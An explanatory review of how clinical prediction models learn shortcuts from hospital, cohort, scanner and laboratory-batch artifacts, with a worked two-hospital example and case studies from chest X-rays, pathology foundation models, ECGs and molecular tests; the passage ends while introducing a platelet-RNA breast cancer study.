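# Shortcut learning from hospital, cohort and platform artifacts in clinical prediction models, and whether residual dependence penalties prevent it

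## How does a clinical model come to read the hospital or the machine instead of the disease?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's measurements to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain disease now (diagnosis) or will have a certain event later (prognosis). Two examples already in use are QRISK, which predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease, and PREDICT, which predicts survival with breast cancer (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*). Researchers often build such models from the pooled records of several hospitals or studies, because a single source rarely has enough patients.

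Records pooled from different hospitals carry traces of where they came from, and hospitals differ in how common the disease is among their patients. A model can therefore score well by identifying the hospital and predicting the disease from that. This form of shortcut learning makes a model look accurate during development and fail on patients from elsewhere. Some proposed remedies correct the data or refit the model at the new hospital. Others, including residual penalties, change the training. These penalties push a model towards errors that are statistically independent of its inputs or of the hospital.

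### Sites, artifacts and scores

The *site* is the hospital, laboratory or collection centre that a patient's data came from. A *cohort* is a group of patients whom researchers recruited and measured together for one study or database, such as the volunteers of the UK Biobank. The *platform* is the instrument, assay or software that produced the measurement. For example, a research centre's 3-tesla MRI scanner and a clinic's older 1.5-tesla scanner are different platforms and produce images of different quality.

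A *batch effect* is a systematic difference between samples that comes from when, where or how someone processed them. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) points out that in gene expression experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once, the processing date may separate the disease groups more strongly than the genes do. An *artifact* is any trace in the data that comes from the site, platform or batch rather than the patient's biology, such as a ruler beside a mole in a clinic's photographs. An artifact becomes a *shortcut* only when the model relies on it and it predicts the outcome in the training data but not among new patients.

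How a model comes to rely on an artifact follows from what training rewards. Write the outcome as 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for a patient without it. The *residual* is the observed outcome minus the model's prediction, so a diseased patient with a predicted risk of 0.7 has a residual of 0.3, and a healthy patient with the same prediction has a residual of −0.7. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks from a family of candidate models the one with the smallest average error over the training patients. With squared error, the version that Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, write out, the quantity to minimise is

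(1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

where n is the number of patients, xᵢ the measurements of patient i, f(xᵢ) the prediction and yᵢ the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome this average squared residual is the *Brier score*. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that gives everybody a risk of 50% scores 0.25. Nothing in the sum separates a biological feature from a trace of the scanner. Whatever lowers the average error is welcome.

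Two other scores describe the finished model's performance. The *AUC* is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, with ties counting half. If a heart-attack model ranks 80 of 100 such pairs correctly, its AUC is 0.80; guessing gives 0.5. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model predicts a 10% risk for a group of patients, one in ten of them has the disease. A model can rank patients well and still predict double the actual risk for every patient.

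These scores depend heavily on which patients are used to compute them. *Internal validation* uses held-out patients from the same source as the training data, usually a random part of it, or several random parts in turn (cross-validation). *External validation* uses patients from a site or cohort that played no part in building the model. A random split puts patients from every site in both halves, so an artifact that helps the model in training helps it just as much in the internal test. Ong Ly and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, and measured an AUC of 0.85 on held-out patients from that collection. On CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, the AUC was 0.73. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology in which 81% lost accuracy on external data, and nearly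 a quarter lost 0.1 or more in AUC. Several other differences between hospitals can also lower a score, so a drop alone doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut.

### The two ingredients

A model can learn a site shortcut only if the data reveal the site and the site is associated with the outcome. Ong Ly and colleagues describe how both conditions arise in routine care, where wards see different proportions of medical conditions and use different hardware and settings. The resulting differences in the signal may be invisible to a doctor but easy for an algorithm to detect.

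Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the formal version. They write about groups of patients, such as men and women, but the algebra holds equally well with a site a in place of the group:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

The left side, which the model estimates, is the probability of the outcome given the patient's data. On the right, p(a | x) is the probability that the patient belongs to site a given the data, and p(y | x, a) is the probability of the outcome for such a patient at that site. If the data identify the site, p(a | x) is 1 for the true site and 0 for the rest, and a flexible model can apply a separate rule at each site. If the data reveal little about the site, the model has to blend the rules. If the rule is the same at every site, knowing the site doesn't improve the prediction.

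A patient's group is much easier to recognise in some data than in others. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to recognise it in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, and the AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. They then marked a random quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, trained disease models on these corrupted labels and tested them on correct ones. Where the group was hard to recognise (an AUC below 0.9), they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Where it was easy, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group, because the model had learned a separate and wrong rule for it. The experiment covered age, sex and race, so it supports the mechanism but does not measure how easily a model can recognise a hospital.

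### Two hospitals, worked through

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 patients. At A 80% have the disease, at B 20%. A biomarker is positive in 70% of diseased and 30% of healthy patients, at both hospitals. Each hospital has its own machine, and the machine leaves a signature in the data that identifies the hospital. Multiplying out gives four kinds of patient:

| Signature | Biomarker | Diseased | Healthy | Share diseased |
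|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 560 | 60 | 0.903 |
| A | negative | 240 | 140 | 0.632 |
| B | positive | 140 | 240 | 0.368 |
| B | negative | 60 | 560 | 0.097 |

The first model sees only the biomarker. Across both hospitals, 700 of the 1,000 positive patients and 300 of the 1,000 negative ones have the disease, so the best predictions are 0.70 and 0.30. When a share p of a group has the disease and the model predicts p for everyone in it, the average squared residual is p(1 − p). This is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both groups, so the Brier score is 0.21. The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn diseased patient gets a higher prediction than a randomly drawn healthy one, with ties counted as half. The diseased patient is positive and the healthy one negative with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Both have the same biomarker result with probability 0.42, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.42/2 =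 0.70.

If the model also receives the signature as an input, its best predictions are the four shares in the last column of the table. At hospital A, 62% of patients are positive, and their average squared residual is 0.903 × 0.097 = 0.0874. The other 38% are negative, and theirs is 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.2327. The weighted average is 0.62 × 0.0874 + 0.38 × 0.2327 = 0.143. Hospital B is the mirror image, so its average is the same. Adding the signature lowers the Brier score by about a third, from 0.21 to 0.143, so ordinary training will select this model.

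The AUC shows where the gain comes from. A patient at A with a negative biomarker now gets a higher risk (0.632) than a patient at B with a positive one (0.368), so everyone at A ranks above everyone at B:

- In 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs the diseased patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, and the order is always right.
- In 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% it is the other way round, and the order is always wrong.
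- In the remaining 32% both come from the same hospital, only the biomarker tells them apart, and the AUC among them is 0.70 as before.

The total is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.70 = 0.864. Within each hospital, the model detects the disease no better than the biomarker did, so the whole gain comes from comparing patients across hospitals.

The model has correctly learned that patients at hospital A have a higher risk. Its predictions are accurate and well calibrated as long as it serves these two hospitals with these patients, so an internal validation would confirm the 0.86.

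A third hospital buys both machines and sends patients to whichever is free, regardless of disease. In half of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient, both used the same machine, and the AUC among these pairs is 0.70. In a quarter of pairs, only the diseased patient used machine A, and the model always ranks the pair correctly. In the remaining quarter, only the healthy patient did, and the ranking is always wrong. The overall AUC is therefore 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.60, whereas the biomarker alone would have kept its AUC of 0.70. If half the patients at the new hospital are diseased, the model with the signature has a Brier score of about 0.286, which is worse than the 0.25 from assigning everyone a 50% risk.

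Performance can fall further when the correlation reverses between training and testing, as it does in the example that *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses to illustrate shortcut learning. If the third hospital puts 80% of its healthy patients and only 20% of its diseased ones on machine A, the same arithmetic gives an AUC of 0.04 + 0.32 × 0.70 = 0.26, which means the model ranks most pairs the wrong way round.

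The 80/20 split is milder than in some real datasets. Developers of COVID-19 radiograph models took positive and negative images from separate datasets, which *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* calls "near worst-case confounding". If all the diseased patients were at one hospital and all the healthy ones at the other, a model using only the hospital signature would reach an AUC of 1.

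### What changes from one site to the next

The third hospital is just one example of how a new site can differ. Sites can differ in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), in the frequency of the disease, P(Y), or in the relation between the inputs X and the outcome Y. These changes affect a model differently and call for different repairs.

A change in the inputs alone is the least harmful kind of shift. For example, a model trained on younger patients may be used on older ones, while patients with the same measurements have the same risk in both groups. If the model estimates that risk correctly across the whole range of measurements, its predictions stay calibrated. The AUC may still rise or fall, because it depends on how widely the new patients' risks are spread.

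Disease frequency can differ widely among datasets for the same task. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports malignant masses in 36 of 78 cases in the test data from Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, iCAD. If only the frequency changes and the disease looks the same everywhere, the AUC stays the same, because it compares the scores of diseased patients with those of healthy ones and does not depend on how many there are of each. Calibration, however, gets worse. In the example above, a positive biomarker meant a risk of 70%. In a clinic where 10% of patients are diseased, it means a risk of 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%, but the model still predicts 70%.

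van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, builds a general rule from this contrast. A diagnostic model usually infers a cause (the disease) from its effects (the symptoms), and a different mix of patients then upsets its calibration and leaves its AUC alone. A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, and the pattern is the reverse. He checked the rule against a registry of cardiovascular models and found that the AUC of prognostic models did vary more in external validation. The comparison is lopsided, however: of the 1,170 validations, only 16 concerned diagnostic models.

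A change is damaging when the same measurements come to indicate a different risk. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes such a change over time at a single US hospital. COVID-19 altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases declined, and the hospital had to retire the algorithm. Between sites, the cause is often that two machines represent the same pathology differently.

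The kind of change a new site brings depends partly on the model's inputs. A third hospital where 50% of patients are diseased changes nothing for the model with the biomarker alone, but it changes the relation between inputs and outcome for the model with the signature. Real sites tend to differ in several respects at once, and Butler and colleagues consider such joint shifts the usual case in healthcare.

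The statistics may also not show why a model fails. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs are distributed differently. The investigators apply a standard correction for a change in P(X), giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but it barely helps. The two hospitals use different monitors, so the same patient would get different readings at each, and the right fix is to calibrate the measurements. Investigators need to know how the data were produced to tell a change in patients from a change in measurement.

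### The causal arrangements behind a shortcut

Causal diagrams record that knowledge. An arrow from one variable to another means that forcing a change in the first would change the second. Three arrangements of arrows account for most of these shortcuts, and a dataset may contain more than one.

**The site alters the measurement.** Both the disease and the site's equipment and habits shape the image (disease → image ← machine ← site). Butler and colleagues explain this with photographs of skin lesions, which show the effects of cancer on the skin but also the markings doctors draw around areas that worry them. Marking conventions differ between clinics. These differences are only noise by themselves, but they become a shortcut when clinics also differ in whom they refer or biopsy, because the marking style then carries information about the diagnosis. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable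 Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes the same problem within one hospital, where each department has its own X-ray equipment and protocols, which set the text, orientation and colouring of the image. If nobody records the department, a pneumonia model learns the link between style and disease, and its predictions become unreliable when the equipment changes.

**The site determines which kinds of patients enter the data.** Specialist centres receive patients whom other doctors have already filtered, and research studies recruit by age and health. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a prostate cancer model trained on research scans, mostly of younger men in a 3-tesla scanner. Its developers want to use it in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners and older patients. Because the cohort determines both age and image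 quality, a model trained on such data may wrongly learn that image quality predicts the risk of cancer.

Selection can also create an association that does not exist in the population. Dockès and colleagues simulate a model that estimates tumour volume from the brightness of a CT image, where brightness is the sum of tumour volume, contrast agent dose and noise. If patients with a low dose seldom enter the training data, more of a given brightness there comes from the contrast agent, and less from the tumour, than in the whole patient population. The model will then tend to underestimate tumours in patients outside that data. In the same simulation, discarding images by their quality does not change the relation between image and volume.

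**Hidden severity drives both treatment and outcome.** Doctors treat the patients who look sickest, so a model that has no measure of severity uses signs of treatment in the record instead. For example, patients too ill to stand have their chest X-rays taken lying down with a portable machine, and *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* notes that the patient's position therefore correlates with severe disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists another example, in which a model can use a chest drain, the treatment for a collapsed lung, as a proxy for the collapse.

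A recorded treatment is informative about a patient only under the local treatment policy. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, using as one input a prescription of donepezil, a common drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. A prescription signals that severe dementia is near if the clinic holds the drug back until symptoms are advanced, but it belongs to a much healthier patient if the clinic prescribes at the first signs. Policy can even make a risk factor look protective. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria describe a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because the hospital had been sending them straight to intensive care. Using that model to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous.

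Removing a variable that reflects hospital practice does not always help. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives an example in which smoking raises the risk of lung cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. The records omit smoking, and hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin. A model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use therefore depends on the local prescribing policy. Removing aspirin from the model does not solve the problem, because aspirin relieves chest pain, so the policy also affects how often patients report it. With these two inputs, the only ordinary prediction that stays the same across hospitals is the overall frequency of lung cancer, which uses no information about the patient.

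## Which image and record models turned out to rely on site artifacts?

The best-documented case closely resembles the two-hospital example. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University network. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

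### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

The team trained the same type of neural network three times: on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. Indiana served only for external validation. The networks reached these AUCs on held-out patients:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
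| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled patients, but only 0.733 among the NIH patients and 0.805 among those from Mount Sinai. As in the worked example, the difference comes from pairs of patients from different hospitals. Given the disease frequencies, in roughly 73% of pairs the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH. When Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, the AUC was still 0.861.

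At Indiana, the AUC of the jointly trained network fell to 0.815. This was still higher than the AUC of either single-hospital network there, so pooling did not obviously harm predictions for new patients, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap widely. However, pooling inflated the internal performance estimate, which was far higher than the network's performance at Indiana.

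Differences in patients and labeling could also explain part of the drop. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. At Mount Sinai, a text-mining program counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other two sites.

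The team therefore ran an experiment that varied only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. They drew five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and shifted cases from one hospital to the other while keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. The third column below shows the AUC for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone, calculated from these rates. In the most extreme cohorts, 99% of the pneumonia patients but only 47% of the others come from the hospital with more disease, so this AUC is 0.5 + (0.99 − 0.47)/2 = 0.76.

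| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | AUC, pooled internal test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the frequencies are equal at the two hospitals, the internal and external results agree. As the frequencies diverge, the internal AUC rises and the external AUC falls. Because the images came from the same two sources throughout, this is strong evidence that the networks relied on which hospital an image came from. The evidence that this shortcut worsened predictions at Indiana is weaker. The statistical tests compared internal with external AUCs rather than the Indiana AUCs with one another, and the confidence interval for the lowest Indiana AUC (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps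 with the interval for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819).

A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. Part of the signal came from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, which look different at each hospital. Cropping out the tokens would not have been enough, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of these were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

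A model built for a single hospital can also rely on such artifacts. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers found out why the task was so easy only after looking through the images by hand: the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. They did not test whether the pneumonia network exploited these differences.

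### COVID-19 and separately collected patients

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the early COVID-19 models, whose positive and negative images came from separate sources. Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly cut from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second, from the Valencia region of Spain, was meant to have fewer differences between sources. One research team had published both its positive and negative images, but the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives came later, from a wider range of hospitals.

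Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the first dataset produced a similar gap, so collecting both groups of patients in one region did not remove the problem.

The team then tested two other explanations for the gap. A smaller network and a logistic regression, which might be less prone to shortcuts than large networks, generalised no better. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently, since published figures tend to show obvious lung damage, whereas a positive laboratory test was enough to enter the Spanish collection. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19.

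They also edited the images. Swapping the left-right marker of a negative image for one typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two sources were positioned differently. These edits did not change the lungs, so they show directly that the networks used features unrelated to the disease.

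Some of these features carry over to outside data. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam passed front to back or back to front, in images from either dataset. If men made up a larger share of positive patients than of negative ones in both datasets, a model could score above chance in both by recognising men, without having learned anything about lungs. External validation doesn't expose such a shortcut, because the correlation behind it also holds at the new site.

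DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They measured a loss of half that performance on outside data. Their claim about the other half is less certain. They showed that shortcuts that also work on outside data were available, and that the networks used positioning, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

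A model may be useless to doctors even if its shortcut works at every site. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns a higher risk of pneumonia to any X-ray from a portable scanner. This rule could hold at many sites, but it would only reflect the doctors' own judgement that the patient was too ill for an ordinary scan.

Later work measured how much difference the choice of patients makes. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared two COVID-19 networks trained on datasets of similar size. One learned from COVIDx, a public compilation of X-rays. The other learned from patients of Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months and all had a laboratory test. Both then faced images from Wisconsin, from 11 Spanish hospitals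 and from MIDRC, a large American collection:

| Training data | Internal AUC | Wisconsin | Spain | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The network with perfect internal accuracy did barely better than chance at other sites, while the one that had looked mediocre performed consistently at all three sites. An AUC of around 0.78 is probably close to what these networks could achieve on chest X-rays without relying on site artifacts.

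The team traced part of the COVIDx result to contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software. A network trained only to detect differences in sharpness, using X-rays of healthy patients, separated COVIDx positives from negatives with an AUC of 0.84. A network trained the same way to detect differences in contrast reached 0.81. On the three external datasets, these networks scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

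These shortcuts are harder to remove than a metal token. Radiologists also use differences in contrast to recognise disease, so a correction may erase part of what the model should learn. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which shortcuts remained even after researchers removed everything in the image except the lungs.

Some popular training methods make a model's features independent of the data source. DeGrave and colleagues note that these methods cannot work when source and diagnosis coincide completely, because removing all information about the source would also remove the information needed to predict the diagnosis.

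### Tissue slides and the centre's signature

Studies often report that a network can recognise the hospital but don't test whether a disease model uses that information. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection from several clinical centres. The network identified the centre with over 95% accuracy, and patients' characteristics and outcomes differed significantly among the centres. Together, these findings make it plausible that a model predicting the outcome would use the centre as a shortcut, but that is still a guess.

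The same question arises in pathology, where cutting, staining and scanning tissue all leave traces in the image. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows matched samples in which lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital is markedly more purple than the same kind of tissue from another. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) cites evidence, including a 2021 study by Howard, that tissue processing adds variation unrelated to biology and that deep networks are sensitive to it.

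In *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology*, Sikaroudi, Hosseini and colleagues (2023) used leave-one-site-out validation, repeatedly training on all hospitals but one and testing on the one left out. Their data came from CAMELYON17, a collection of lymph node slides from five hospitals, in which the task is to tell tumour from normal tissue. During training, accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals rose almost smoothly, while accuracy at the excluded hospital fluctuated. The team attributes this to the network learning hospital-specific features alongside useful ones.

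How much accuracy a network lost depended on the hospital and on the network's earlier training. A network trained from scratch classified 93.0% of the images correctly at the first hospital and 81.1% at the fifth, where the images differ noticeably in colour from those at most of the others. KimiaNet, which had already been trained on tumour slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA, a public American collection to which many hospitals contributed), averaged 97.2% across the five hospitals after further training. It averaged 98.1% when the researchers also randomly varied the colours and sharpness of the training images.

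In this experiment, unlike in the pneumonia study, Sikaroudi and colleagues took equal numbers of tumour and normal images from each hospital, so knowing the hospital did not help predict whether an image showed tumour. The losses at the fifth hospital therefore reflect unfamiliar colours and tissue rather than a shortcut based on each hospital's disease frequency.

KimiaNet is an early example of an approach that now dominates the field. Developers train a large *foundation model* on very many slides without diagnostic labels. The model converts each small image patch into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and hospitals or researchers then train a simple classifier on the embeddings for their own task. This type of training rewards a model for capturing any difference between images, including differences in staining, so even large and varied data may not teach it to disregard which laboratory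 a slide came from.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches from TCGA, which covered five cancer types and five medical centres. A logistic regression on the embeddings predicted the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all ten. The cancer type was harder. With the model Phikon-v2, for example, the regression identified the centre in 99.3% of cases and the cancer type in 83.0%.

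To compare the two signals, the team defined a *robustness index*. For every patch, they find the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and compute

R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts summed over all patches. If 30 of a typical patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 25 share its centre, R is 30/25 = 1.2. That was the value for Virchow2, the only model above 1. The others included UNI2-h at 0.93, Phikon at 0.84 and its successor Phikon-v2 at 0.74, so a newer version is not always more robust. The index compares two signals and does not measure the strength of either. In this dataset, embeddings made of random numbers would also score about 1, because a random neighbour is as likely to share the cancer type as the centre (21% in both cases).

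A classifier may not use the information about the centre that an embedding encodes. de Jong and colleagues therefore examined the errors of a simple classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. They looked at the neighbours that caused each error, using only breast and colon cancer because all five centres had supplied slides for both. If the centre played no role, one in five of these misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

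That result ties the nearest-neighbour method's errors to the centre. The evidence is less direct for logistic regression, which can give little weight to the centre-related part of the embedding. Logistic regression was wrong more often on the patches that the nearest-neighbour method misclassified because of their centre, but some of those patches may be hard for any method to classify.

In a later, larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) built a public benchmark called PathoROB and applied it to 20 foundation models. PathoROB covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). All 20 models had robustness deficits, to very different degrees. The researchers could identify the medical centre that most patches came from using any model's embeddings,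 a result that HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reproduces.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that scores in the study's preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and tended to be higher for models trained on more data (a correlation of 0.69). These scores appear to have a maximum of 1, so they are not comparable with the earlier ratio, on which Virchow2 reached 1.2.

PathoROB also tests diagnostic classifiers built on the models' embeddings, and those built on models with a low robustness index generalised less well. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the sample's hospital had supplied almost exclusively healthy samples. Kömen and colleagues found that more robust models and corrections applied afterwards made such errors less likely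 but did not eliminate them.

More recent work suggests that developers can weaken the site signature considerably. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training aimed at staining and scanner differences raised the PathoROB index of every model tested by 0.048 to 0.366, bringing most to around 0.9. The embeddings grouped tissue of the same class almost as well as before. However, the index measures how embeddings are arranged, and a better arrangement does not guarantee accurate diagnoses at a new hospital whose slides look different.

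### Electrocardiograms and the machine that recorded them

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, but different machines and software versions could also leave traces in it. In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) checked for such traces. They trained networks to predict a heart attack within 30 days from the ECGs of patients who came to eight Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. About 5.8% of the 44,370 visits had that outcome.

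The check used a separate model that received no heart signal, only the ECG machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. Its AUC was 0.495, no better than guessing. Even if the ECG networks could recognise the machine, this would not have improved their predictions, because the machine did not predict the outcome in this region. The test would miss any artifact that these details do not capture.

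The team also tested whether the networks were using age and sex as a shortcut. They had pretrained the networks to predict both from about 840,000 ECGs of other patients, which raised the best AUC for heart attacks from 0.79 to 0.85. Older people and men have more heart attacks, so the networks might only have learned to estimate facts already in the patient's record. With age and sex added as separate inputs, the best network's AUC was 0.814 without pretraining and up to 0.853 with it, so most of the gain came from something else in the signal.

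The reassuring result for the machines applies only to this dataset. Nyström and colleagues also used PTB-XL, a public dataset of 21,748 mostly older ECGs, 25.1% of which show a heart attack. They kept the two datasets separate, training the network on one and then adapting it to the other. If they had pooled them, a model that identified only which dataset an ECG came from would have reached an AUC of about 0.70.

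## Which molecular tests turned out to rely on batch or platform?

Molecular tests look for disease in the RNA, protein or microbial DNA of a blood, tissue or stool sample. Researchers found some of the artifacts in the X-ray studies by looking at the images, but they can't see a batch effect by looking at a table of 20,000 gene measurements. A sample is also handled by more people and machines than an X-ray is before it becomes a row in that table.

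### How processing enters the measurement

Samples begin to differ before they reach the laboratory. Blood cells remain active in the tube, so the RNA in a sample depends on how long it stood and at what temperature. The laboratory then extracts RNA or DNA with reagents that vary slightly between manufacturing lots. Instruments drift, so the results also depend on the order in which a technician runs the samples. If all the patients' samples are run in the first week and all the controls' in the second, the drift looks like an effect of the disease. Results also depend on the platform, since a microarray measures gene activity by the brightness of probes, while a sequencer counts fragments of genetic material, called *reads*.

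Microbiome measurements, which estimate the amounts of different microbes from their DNA or RNA, can also be distorted by traces of foreign DNA from extraction kits and laboratory surfaces. These traces matter little in stool, which contains so many bacteria, but they can determine the result in blood or tumour tissue, as *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* points out. In *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe a sample that seemed to contain 656,503 reads from a fungus. Almost all of these reads matched the same 80-letter stretch of the fungal genome, and 58 of those letters were identical to an artificial sequence from the sequencing process.

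The last step before the analysis is *normalisation*, a calculation that puts all samples on a common scale. The simplest version divides each count by the sample's total. More elaborate versions also use the batch labels or information from other samples. They can remove differences between laboratories but can also introduce new ones.

### Many features, few patients

A batch effect that is too small to notice in any one gene can be obvious across hundreds. Suppose that slower processing at one hospital raises a gene's measured activity by 0.2 standard deviations. That gene alone identifies the hospital with an AUC of only 0.56. If m genes shift by this amount and vary independently, the AUC of their average is

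Φ(0.2 × √m / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 100 genes this is 0.92, and for 400 it is 0.998. Real genes vary together, which slows the gain, but a test with thousands of features has plenty to average.

Having few patients makes the problem worse. When there are more features than patients, a linear model can usually separate the training patients perfectly, even with randomly assigned diagnoses. Many rules therefore fit the data equally well, and one cannot tell from the training error which reflect biology. Cross-validation catches rules that fit random noise, because the noise differs in the held-out patients, but it misses rules that fit a batch effect shared by the training and held-out patients.

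An early disputed test looked for ovarian cancer in patterns of blood proteins, measured with a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass. In *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, Petricoin and colleagues (2002) reported that the test identified all 50 cancers in a masked test set and misclassified three of 66 women without cancer. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, compared three sets of spectra from the same research group and found that a pattern from one set did not work in the others. In one set, they could separate cancers from controls using regions of the spectrum that contained only noise, which suggests that the laboratory had processed the cancer and control samples differently. In another, the procedure seemed to have changed midway through the experiment.

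### Platelets from six hospitals

Earlier studies had found that the RNA in platelets, the blood cells that form clots, differs between cancer patients and healthy people, possibly because platelets take up RNA from the tumour. In *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* (2023), Liefaard, Moore and colleagues tried to build a blood test on this difference. They sequenced platelet RNA from 266 women with breast cancer and 212 without, from six hospitals in Amsterdam, Utrecht, Vienna and Boston. All six hospitals followed the same published protocol for isolating platelets, and one laboratory in Amsterdam did all the sequencing.

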